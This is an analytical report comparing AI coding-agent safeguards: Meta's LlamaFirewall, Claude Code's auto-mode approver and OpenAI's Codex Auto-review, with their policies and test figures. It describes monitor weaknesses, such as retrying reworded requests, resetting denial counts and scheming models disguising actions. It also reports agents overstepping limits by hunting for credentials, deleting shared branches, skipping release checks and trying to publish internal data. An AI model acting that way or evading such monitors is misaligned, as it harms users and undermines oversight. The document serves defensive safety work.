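CodeShield guards against mistakes as well as attacks. In Meta's second worked case, a developer asks a coding agent to add a feature that filters an application's users by email domain. The agent copies a database query from a popular online post. The post isn't malicious, but its code would let an outsider tamper with the query. PromptGuard 2 finds nothing because nobody is trying to manipulate the agent. CodeShield rejects the code, and the agent rewrites it until it passes.

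Meta's conclusion that "unsafe code never lands" is stronger than its own figures support. On hand-labelled code samples, 50 per programming language, CodeShield had a recall of 79% and a precision of 96%, so it missed about one insecure sample in five. Meta acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that the scanner may miss flaws that depend on context.

Letting the agent retry could make this worse, because CodeShield will accept a second attempt that is still insecure but in a way no rule covers. A clear explanation of the original flaw would make that less likely, since the agent could then fix it directly.

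CodeShield's 96% precision would also probably be lower in ordinary use. If half the code in the test was insecure, the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, if only 5% of everyday code were insecure, about 56% of CodeShield's alarms would be correct. That may still be acceptable, since a false alarm usually only means the agent has to try again.

### Production use and upkeep

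Chennabasappa and colleagues say that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production, but they don't name the products or specify which scanners run in them. They describe AlignmentCheck as experimental.

Meta gives no production figures for PromptGuard 2 or AlignmentCheck, and its production figures for CodeShield cover only speed. CodeShield's quick scan resolves about 90% of inputs, usually in under 70 milliseconds, and the remaining 10% can take more than 300 milliseconds. Meta doesn't report how often CodeShield blocked code in production or how many of those blocks were mistaken.

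PromptGuard 2 was still available in 2026, when Liu obtained both versions by accepting Meta's licence terms, but this doesn't show whether Meta still maintains LlamaFirewall. Maintenance matters especially for PromptGuard 2 because it looks for known styles of attack, and attackers can switch to new ones. OpenAI could update Operator's monitor for all its users, but a developer who uses PromptGuard 2 has to install any new version Meta releases or retrain the classifier themselves. In the meantime, they can add their own rule for an attack they have already seen.

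## How does Claude Code's auto mode decide what may run?

The approver in Claude Code's auto mode does much the same job as Meta's AlignmentCheck, but it has moved past the experimental stage, and Anthropic now runs it by default in most Claude Code sessions.

Claude Code runs on a programmer's machine, where it can access their files, their shell and often their company's servers. In manual mode, it asks the user before most edits and commands. Before auto mode, people who tired of the prompts could turn them off or set up a sandbox, which needs new configuration for each additional resource the agent must access. Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for the people who were turning the prompts off.

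### Four threats, two of them central

Anthropic's March 2026 description of auto mode listed four threats: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and models that pursue goals of their own. An honest mistake is when a model misjudges how much an action will affect, such as by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. Anthropic tuned the approver to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had seen real examples of both in internal testing, but blocking an action can also stop the other threats.

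Overeager actions are hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. In a third, a check failed before a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

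The "clean up old branches" case comes from the same log. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. It's hard to say whether the agent was overeager or misunderstood the request, but the approver only has to detect that the user never asked for that deletion.

### The path of a tool call

Most tool calls never reach the approver. Claude Code first applies fixed rules that allow tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also applies the user's own rules at this point, so a test command the user has chosen to always allow runs without waiting for a review.

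Auto mode suspends the broadest of these personal rules. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, allows almost anything, because the agent can write a Python program to do it. Anthropic says that nearly half of active command-line users had a rule about this broad in June 2026. Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic's configuration guide warns that they can still allow destructive options their authors didn't foresee. Cautious users can send every shell command to the approver instead, which adds a delay each time.

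Next, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a review. Programmers normally keep a project under version control, which records every change, so they can inspect and undo the edits later. The edits also remain in the record that the approver reads, so if the agent writes a script and then tries to run it, the approver can judge what the script would do. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the approver does review changes to certain sensitive files inside the project, such as Claude Code's own settings.

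Everything else goes to the approver, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Deleting branches on a server takes a shell command, so the approver would review it.

The review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the call, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the call runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same material again with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Processing the material again takes little extra computation because the system can reuse most of its work from the first stage. The second stage can allow a call that the first stage blocked, but it doesn't review calls that the first stage allowed.

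### Block rules, consent and the trust boundary

Both stages follow the same written policy. Anthropic's default version had more than twenty block rules in March, in four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting shared history, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logs, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code from an unknown source, searching for credentials |
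| Bypassing review or affecting others | Releasing to production, changing jobs the agent didn't create |

The approver checks whether a block rule matches, then whether an exception applies, and then whether the user authorised the action. It should judge a command by its real effect, however the agent has worded it. If the agent chains several commands, the approver treats them as one action.

Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) published some of the rules on launch day, including one on deleting branches on a server. The exception for local file operations didn't cover remote branches, so whether the agent could delete them depended on the user's consent. The policy treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches" is related to deleting a batch of shared branches but doesn't authorise it, so the approver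 should block the command.

Many of the rules also depend on what the approver treats as external. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) explains that the approver trusts the folder the agent is working in and the servers already linked to that project. Everything else is external until someone lists it as trusted, including the company's own cloud storage. The approver may therefore block a new user's routine upload to a colleague's storage folder.

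Users and administrators write these lists in ordinary prose, much as they would describe their systems to a new engineer. The approver ignores any list stored in the project's folder. Otherwise, someone could publish a project whose settings marked an unsafe server as trusted.

Anthropic's August account describes a case in which one of the company's own agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The approver blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do.

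### After a block

When the approver blocks a call, Claude Code returns the denial to the agent as the tool's result, with instructions to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. An agent blocked from deleting the shared branches might then delete only the local ones or ask the user what they meant.

After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops relying on the approver and asks the user. This limits how many variations on a forbidden action an agent can try. If the approver had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt (its measured miss rate on overeager actions), at least one of three attempts would get through about 43% of the time, and at least one of ten about 85%. Real attempts would resemble one another, so the approver would probably repeat most of its verdicts, but an agent could still improve its chances by retrying.

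Some runs, such as automated overnight jobs, have nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the call but lets the agent keep working. A false alarm therefore no longer ends an overnight job, but the limit also no longer stops an agent that keeps trying.

### Checking work that the agent delegates

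An agent can start a subagent, a helper that works on part of the task and reports back. This is a problem for an approver that relies on the user's words, because the subagent's instructions come from the main agent. If the main agent told a subagent to delete every old branch on the server, the approver checking the subagent's actions would mistake that instruction for the user's.

The approver therefore checks the assignment before the helper starts, while it can still compare the assignment with what the user asked for. It can refuse the assignment. Claude Code then reviews each of the helper's actions the same way it reviews the main agent's.

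The approver makes a third check when the helper finishes, because even a helper given a harmless assignment could have read planted instructions along the way. The approver reviews everything the helper did, and if it finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the helper's report before the main agent reads it. The main agent still receives the report, so this check depends on the agent heeding the warning.

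### Why the approver reads so little

In the March design, the approver received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's own writing, so the agent couldn't sway the approver by claiming, for example, that the old branches belonged to it. Anthropic also left out the results of tool calls, because hostile text enters through them.

The approver often doesn't need the missing text. If an instruction in a file leads the agent to send the project's passwords to a stranger, the approver can still detect that the user never asked for this.

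Anthropic also tried showing the approver the agent's messages and the tool results, but the approver then did worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, leaving only tool calls, the approver missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

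These results support the design only weakly. Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives, and with 52 overeager actions in the set, a difference of two or three could be chance. It also doesn't report separate results for adding the agent's messages and adding the tool results, so either could have caused the drop. The distinction matters for AlignmentCheck, which reads the agent's reasoning but not the web pages.

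The design withholds information that the approver sometimes needs. In the branch case, the approver receives the command but not the list of branches that the server returned, so it can't distinguish three abandoned experiments from a colleague's unfinished work. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the approver can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. It also can't detect a bad motive that appears only in the agent's reasoning, so Anthropic regards monitoring that reasoning as a complement to the approver.

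Anthropic has since started giving the approver CLAUDE.md, a file of programmers' standing instructions for a project, which the agent also receives. An instruction never to overwrite shared history therefore affects both what the agent does and what the approver allows. But the file usually comes with the project, so a stranger who wrote the project may have written the instructions too. Anthropic doesn't let projects supply the lists of trusted servers, but it does let them supply CLAUDE.md, and it doesn't explain how much the file can influence a decision.

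### The probe that scans what the agent reads

Shielding the approver doesn't protect the agent, which still reads every file and web page it opens. A probe therefore scans tool results before the agent receives them, as in the Chrome extension, and adds a warning to any that look like an attack.

To succeed, an attack must get past the probe or persuade the agent despite the warning. The agent must then propose an action that the approver accepts without having read the attack. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than defeating either check alone. As with Google's critic, the argument is weaker for attacks that stay within the user's task.

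Anthropic's March account gave figures only for the approver. It gave no detection or false-alarm rate for the probe, and no result for the two defences together.

### What the March tests found

Anthropic tested the approver on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside, many of them disguised.

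| Test set | Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The fast stage alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls. The reasoning stage released all but about 40 of them. It also released roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the fast stage had caught.

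The 17% is the most important figure, since overeager actions are the approver's main target, and also the least certain. It amounts to 9 misses in 52. A standard way to find the range of true rates compatible with such a result is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the interval for the share of overeager actions the approver misses runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% for the fast stage is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

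The interval is also valid only if the 52 cases are typical, and they may be easier than most. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or where the action was flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out actions nobody noticed. It also used the same set to tune the fast stage and to compare what the approver should read, so the approver may do worse on new cases.

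The result for data leaks has a much narrower interval, from about 4% to 7%, because the set is larger. But Anthropic generated the leak attempts in that set, and real leaks may look different. For example, an overeager agent might include a customer's details in a public bug report without trying to disguise anything, and the action would look like ordinary work.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate may not carry over to other companies. Anthropic's employees probably work with settings that already name the company's trusted servers, while a new customer starts with almost none listed. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include those that would normally skip the approver. If they do, the false-alarm rate among calls that reach the approver would be higher.

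This makes one piece of evidence from real use hard to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, had included a denial since mid-May 2026, and presents this as evidence that the approver is useful. That may be right, but with a 0.4% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a session with 26 reviewed calls would have a 10% chance of at least one denial even if the agent did nothing dangerous. A breakdown of the denials into correct and mistaken ones would settle the question.

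### Most misses misread consent

Anthropic examined the overeager actions that the approver let through. In most cases, the approver had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten history, but had wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the project. The agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of the work and can destroy other people's changes. The approver treated the user's request as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one.

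The branch case could go wrong in the same way. If the user had agreed an hour earlier to delete one branch from the server, the approver might treat that as permission for the agent to delete thirty more.

Anthropic tried rewriting the approver's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The instructions are hard to get right because people rarely spell out everything they want. An approver that requires an exact instruction for every step will block a lot of work the user obviously intended, as the version without the user's messages did, but one that infers too much will approve actions the user would have refused.

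The current rules are stricter about consent. To release a blocked action, the user must name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. Telling the agent "you can force-push" isn't enough, but telling it to force-push a particular branch is. An approval normally covers only one action, not the next similar one. These rules address both mistakes Anthropic described, but their effect is unknown because Anthropic hasn't published a new miss rate for the 52 actions.

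The approver also treats a user's prohibitions as binding. If the user writes "don't push", it should block attempts to send changes to the server until the user lifts the restriction. But it has to find that message in the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, so the restriction is lost if the message is removed. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes advice to an agent from controls that the software enforces, and a restriction stated in conversation is somewhere between the two. A user who needs a guarantee can write a fixed deny rule, which Claude Code applies before it consults the approver.

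### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan, and an administrator had to approve its use. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that auto mode might let some risky actions through, especially when the user's intent was unclear, and recommended using it in isolated environments.

Willison objected that an AI check can give different answers to the same question, and he preferred a sandbox whose limits don't depend on a model's judgement. He also noted that the default rules let the agent install any software package the project already listed. If an attacker had tampered with one of those packages, as had happened to the LiteLLM package that day, the approver would probably allow the installation. A sandbox wouldn't detect the tampering either, but it could limit what the package did next.

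On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. It based the decision partly on a study in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers, so that administrators could evaluate it first.

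Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan for people who work in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Manual mode is the default for automated runs and for sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

Anthropic has changed its advice along with the default. It no longer limits its recommendation of auto mode to isolated environments, but it still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who does this, leaving auto mode to check each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use auto mode but block the most dangerous commands with fixed rules.

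### How the rules have changed

The rules have changed repeatedly since March. Matins (2026), a newsletter that tracks Claude Code, dates one update to 19 June. From then on, the approver blocked commands that throw away a programmer's unsaved changes unless the user had asked to discard them. According to Anthropic's release notes, it also blocked commands that dismantle cloud infrastructure unless the user had named the specific system. The same update stopped scheduled tasks and automatic triggers from approving actions on the user's behalf.

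In August, Anthropic described three further changes. The first was a category of hard denies, which the user's consent can't override. By default, this category includes sending code or secrets to an outside party. To do that, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This removes consent as a source of error for data leaks, but consent can still permit most destructive actions, including the force-push and the branch deletion. A hard deny is also less certain than a fixed rule in the software, because the approver must still recognise the leak.

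The second change concerned where the agent sends code. An upload that is routine when it goes to a team's private repository (the store that holds a project's files and history) can be a serious leak when it goes to a public one. The approver now considers whether the destination is public, private or trusted. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the approver assumes a repository is private unless its address, or something the approver can read in the conversation, indicates otherwise. If the agent looks up whether a repository is public, the approver may not see the result. A public repository with an uninformative name could therefore be treated as private, although the approver is meant to block passwords and personal data in either case.

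With the third change, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the approver. Because the software runs the check, the agent can't misreport the result. This restores some of the information the approver lost when Anthropic removed tool results from its input, without exposing it to whatever else the agent has read. A similar check on who last changed each branch would help with the "clean up old branches" case.

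Other changes have loosened the rules. In March, the approver blocked any change sent directly to a project's main branch, because this bypasses review by colleagues. It now allows such changes by default, although it still checks their content, and the server may have its own protections. A team that relied on the original rule has to add an instruction for Claude Code to ask first.

Anthropic has also replaced the model behind the approver. The March figures come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. The newer model may well judge consent better, but the 17% miss rate and the 0.4% false-alarm rate were measured with a model and a set of rules that most users no longer have.

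In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now check the agent's actions as part of the same exchange that produces them. If the server can review a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses to run that action. Some company networks strip out the server's answers, and until recently Claude Code then sent its own requests to the approver. On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) ended that fallback for users who have turned off usage reporting or remote feature settings, except on three large cloud platforms. When the server can't check an action, Claude Code now either asks those users to approve it or denies it, unless they restore the fallback.

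## How does Codex Auto-review decide, and how does it differ from auto mode?

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, an approver that answers Codex permission requests that would otherwise go to the user. It reviews a command only if Codex asks to run it outside the sandbox, while Claude Code's approver reviews most shell commands.

Before then, Codex users could answer these requests themselves or turn on Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and the requests. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent requests made people less safe, because some switched to Full Access and others approved commands they didn't understand. People also wrote exceptions that were far too broad. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, and one configuration file allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself without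 asking.

### What Codex can do without a review

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) describes the standard limits. In a version-controlled project, Codex can change most files, but not the folders that hold the version history and Codex's own settings. It can read most files on the machine, because programming tools often depend on files outside the project, but it has no network access. It could therefore read a password stored outside the project, but would need approval to upload it.

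OpenAI acknowledges that Codex can still cause harm within these limits. For example, it might alter a file that one of the user's own programs later runs outside the sandbox.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, the reviewer receives a request when Codex wants to:

- run a command with wider permissions than the sandbox gives it
- make a network connection that the sandbox blocks
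- edit a file outside the folders it may change
- use a connected app or service in a way that needs approval
- visit a new website with its browser tool.

The safeguard for commands, connections and file edits doesn't depend on the agent identifying a risk, because the sandbox blocks the action if Codex doesn't request approval. Operator's confirmations were weaker in this respect, because they appeared only if the model identified a step as needing one.

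Connected apps are an exception. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that a call always needs approval if the app labels it destructive. This protection relies on the app's developer to label calls correctly, and a mislabeled destructive call might run without review.

Some requests never go to the reviewer. If Codex asks to control another application on the computer, the user still has to answer. If a user's rule allows a command to run outside the sandbox, the command runs without review. OpenAI advises users to keep these rules narrow, since a broad one can remove the boundary that Auto-review is supposed to guard.

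Turning on Auto-review changes only who answers approval requests and doesn't loosen the sandbox. In OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, the user was still the default reviewer, so people had to opt in to Auto-review.

### How the reviewer reaches a decision

The reviewer is a separate Codex agent that only decides whether one proposed action should run. In April, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and judging what the user wanted. They don't explain why they chose a low setting, but every review delays the agent and uses extra computing power.

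The reviewer receives the exact action that Codex proposes and a shortened record of the conversation. The record typically includes the user's messages, the progress updates shown to the user, and relevant tool calls with their results. It leaves out Codex's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing information with read-only checks, such as opening a file, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

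The reviewer then weighs the risk of the action against how clearly the user authorised it:

| Risk | Decision |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Can go ahead if the policy allows it |
| High | Needs sufficient authorisation from the user, and no rule may forbid it |
| Critical | Denied |

The policy mainly covers sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords and other credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and causing damage that is hard to undo. OpenAI publishes the default policy with Codex's source code. Companies can replace the part that describes their own circumstances, and individual users can write their own policy unless their company has set one.

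If the review itself fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the delay isn't evidence of danger.

Given the earlier request to "clean up old branches", Codex has to ask before deleting branches from a shared server, because that requires the network. It should also have to ask before deleting branches on the user's own machine, because the sandbox protects the folder that records them. The reviewer can read the list of branches the server returned and may notice that one contains a colleague's recent work. Auto mode's approver doesn't receive that list.

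The reviewer must still decide whether "clean up old branches" authorises the deletion, which is the kind of question auto mode's approver most often got wrong. More information about the branches makes the danger clearer, but the reviewer still can't be sure from it what the user meant. The reviewer also reads Codex's updates, so if Codex has told the user that every branch is abandoned, that claim could influence the decision.

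### What happens after a denial

When the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue only if it finds a substantially safer way. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

An agent under pressure to finish a task might keep rewording its request until the reviewer accepts it. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts to game the reviewer, and Codex stops the agent automatically after repeated denials. In the version OpenAI documented in May, the limit was 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The count covers one turn, which is the agent's work in response to one user message.

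An approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixed harmless requests with dangerous ones could avoid the first limit. The second limit would still catch it if the reviewer denied more than about one request in five. In ordinary work, judging by OpenAI's figures, the reviewer denies only about one in a hundred.

Users can also overrule a denial by choosing the blocked action from a list of up to ten recent ones. Codex may then retry that exact action once, but the override doesn't cover similar actions later. The retry also goes through the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users permit it.

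This is narrower than most human approvals. In manual mode, a user can approve a type of action for the rest of a session, and a later command of the same type may be much more dangerous than the first.

### What happens to 10,000 actions

The illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, from Trębacz and colleagues, breaks down as follows:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
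| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests it received, or 99.0%. OpenAI separately reports an approval rate of 99.1%, which it measured on a sample of internal work from March 2026. If actions inside the sandbox also count as approved, the rate is

(9,280 + 713) / 10,000 = 99.93%.

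In manual mode, all 720 requests would have gone to the user. With Auto-review, Codex asked the user three times, a 240-fold reduction that OpenAI rounds to "roughly 200x". The ratio rests on so few requests that a fourth would have lowered it to 180-fold. It may also overstate the benefit for people who approve whole types of action in manual mode, since they would have fewer requests to answer.

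These figures measure convenience. An approver that allowed everything would have a 100% approval rate and never interrupt anyone. Assessing the system's safety would require knowing how many of the 713 approved requests were dangerous, which the snapshot doesn't show.

The seven denials among 720 requests, a 99.0% approval rate, could reflect very different levels of safety. If the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous requests, there were at most about eight, and it probably approved no more than one. If it catches only half, there could have been 14, of which it approved seven.

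The effective approval rate of 99.93% is even less informative about the reviewer, because 9,280 of the approvals involved no decision. A company could raise the rate just by enlarging the sandbox. In an example from its own settings, OpenAI (2026) lets Codex change anything in a folder called "development", which could contain many projects. Edits there would no longer need a review, so the rate would probably rise even though the reviewer was no better.

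The 99.1% figure gives some evidence about false alarms. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, and the reviewer denied about 0.9% of them. That would be the false-alarm rate if the users were always right. But some users approve requests without understanding them, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for building Auto-review, so some of those denials may have been correct.

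By the end of April, Auto-review mode accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed within OpenAI. This suggests that its denials rarely got in employees' way, but that would also be true if the reviewer were too lenient.

### How many dangerous actions it catches

OpenAI's ordinary internal work contains too few dangerous actions to test the reviewer well, so Trębacz and colleagues used sets that included artificial cases. They report the reviewer's recall:

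| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, three categories | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The reviewer missed about one in ten of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and operations that can't be undone. Auto mode's approver missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test. The difference doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions, while OpenAI's were synthetic and may have been easier or harder. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't tell how uncertain its result is.

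The 99.3% recall for prompt injection covers attacks that try to run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added the other categories, including destructive deletions and tampering with data, recall fell to 90.2%. OpenAI reports that figure only in a footnote, though it better summarizes the whole test.

The reviewer must have done considerably worse on the added categories for the average to fall so far. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases each category contained. The reviewer would have caught about 81% of the added cases if they made up half the test, or about 63% if they made up a quarter.

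OpenAI says that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. This is plausible, because a test that treats deleting a temporary file as dangerous will count a sensible approval as a miss. But "often" leaves room for real mistakes, and OpenAI doesn't report a score with the disputed cases removed. It's also easier to judge a case trivial when you know the reviewer allowed it.

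Excusing minor harm in a prompt injection test is also a problem because an agent that deletes an unimportant file on a stranger's instructions is no longer working for the user, even if the loss is small. OpenAI designed Auto-review to block instructions from untrusted content that conflict with the user's. An approver that allows a small first step can review the next one only if that step also crosses the sandbox boundary.

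OpenAI's MonitoringBench test used a different unit, the whole run. It counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which makes a high score easier to reach. If a run contained nine harmful actions and the reviewer had an independent 30% chance of catching each, it would reject at least one of them in 96% of such runs.

The rejected action also needn't be the harmful one. A reviewer that wrongly rejected 1% of harmless actions would reject at least one action in about 63% of 100-action runs, even if it couldn't recognise danger at all. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless runs the reviewer would have interrupted on this benchmark, so it's hard to tell how much of the 96.1% comes from recognising harmful actions. A late rejection might also come after the damage is done.

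In each of these tests, recall covers only the actions sent to the reviewer. In use, the reviewer never sees actions inside the sandbox. If a fifth of an agent's harmful actions stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer caught 90.3% of the rest, it would catch about 72% of the total. The real share that stays inside is unknown, and harm there may be less severe because the agent can't reach the network. But the figures also leave out the model's own resistance to harmful actions, which could prevent many of them before any check is needed.

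### OpenAI's cautions

OpenAI's human and automated red-teamers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user hadn't approved. Trębacz and colleagues said they were working on fixes but didn't expect this kind of reviewer to ever offer firm guarantees. They didn't publish how many attempts the red-teamers made or how many succeeded.

OpenAI also warns against relying on Auto-review to stop a scheming model, one that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. The reviewer doesn't read the agent's hidden reasoning, which might reveal a bad motive, so OpenAI recommends a separate monitor for that reasoning.

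Within OpenAI, Auto-review is one of several controls. OpenAI requires its staff to keep Codex in a sandbox, so they can't switch to Full Access. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex keeps logs of requests, approvals and results. If security software reports unusual behaviour, another AI agent uses the logs to investigate and passes its analysis to the security team. A programmer who uses Auto-review at home may have only the sandbox and the reviewer, so OpenAI's good experience might not apply to them.

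OpenAI hopes eventually to trust agents with the same permissions as employees. In April, Trębacz and colleagues placed this in the "far future", though they added in a footnote that this might mean as soon as late 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI still described conservative sandbox limits as the default for Codex. It was also using Auto-review, along with sandboxing and other controls, for its own persistent agents. The April figures came from a different setting, coding work with a reviewer running on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

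### Two different places to draw the line

Auto-review and auto mode both let a model answer permission requests, but they differ in which actions the model reviews and what information it receives about them.

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | A request to go beyond the sandbox or to use certain apps and websites | Any action that the software's fixed rules or the user's own rules don't already allow |
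| What the approver reads | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results | User's messages, tool calls and the project's standing instructions |
| What it doesn't read | Agent's hidden reasoning | Agent's messages and reasoning, and most tool results |
| What nobody reviews | Actions inside the sandbox and commands that the user's rules allow | Reading and searching with built-in tools, most edits in the project folder, and commands that the user's narrow rules allow |
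| After 3 denials in a row | Codex ends the turn | Claude Code asks the user, if one is available |

Suppose an agent decides that a folder of experimental results is clutter and deletes it with a shell command. The folder is inside the project, but the user hasn't saved it to version control. Codex's sandbox allows changes inside the project, so the command runs without review. In Claude Code, the command would normally go to the approver, which could detect that the user never asked for the deletion.

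The sandbox works better than an approver when it's hard to tell what a command will do. If an agent runs a long program that secretly tries to upload a file, Claude Code's approver has to detect this from the record before the program starts. Codex can run the program in the sandbox, where the operating system blocks the upload even if nobody has understood the code. This protection is lost if Codex asks to run the program outside the sandbox and the reviewer approves.

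Auto mode therefore depends more on its approver's judgement, while Codex depends more on how well the sandbox fits the work. A tight sandbox sends many routine actions to the reviewer, and a loose one leaves more harmful actions unreviewed. When too many harmless requests need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox to allow specific folders or commands instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

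OpenAI also lets its reviewer see tool results, which Anthropic withholds. The reviewer can use them to check facts, such as whether a branch is still active or a storage location is public. But if text in those results misled the agent, it may reach the reviewer too, a risk that Anthropic mostly avoids.

Anthropic's approver did worse on overeager actions when given the fuller record. OpenAI's reviewer, however, had 99.3% recall on three kinds of injection, which suggests that a reviewer can read tool results and still reject most attacks. These results don't conflict, because the companies used different models, policies and test cases.

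## Do automated approvers catch more than people do?

Anthropic and OpenAI both built their coding approvers partly on the claim that people who get too many permission requests stop reading them. Researchers call this approval fatigue. If the claim is right, an approver can improve safety without matching an attentive expert, because it only has to do better than the distracted person who would otherwise handle the requests.

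OpenAI compared Auto-review with its users only on requests the users had approved, so the direct evidence comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's main test, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But the people in that test had little reason to be careful, and Anthropic hasn't published a comparison with programmers who carefully review changes to their own work.

### What approval rates show

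In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic reads this as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve requests without checking them. Auto mode's approver allowed 99.6% of the ordinary tool calls in its March test, which doesn't mean it failed to check them. The more important figure is how often people approve the few dangerous requests, and the overall rate doesn't measure that.

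The comparison with plans is also weak. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, but they have little reason to reject a request to run the project's tests. The rise from 93% to 97% is consistent with growing fatigue, but also with a newer model that proposes fewer bad commands.

Users' settings are better evidence that they dislike the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. About half of command-line users had their own standing rules for shell commands in June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. When nobody is reviewing commands, auto mode adds a check.

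People who turn off the prompts may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. An earlier Anthropic study, as summarised by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped checking each step in advance and started watching for trouble. This can work when an agent gradually strays from its task, but an interruption comes too late once a command has deleted a database.

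### What independent studies found

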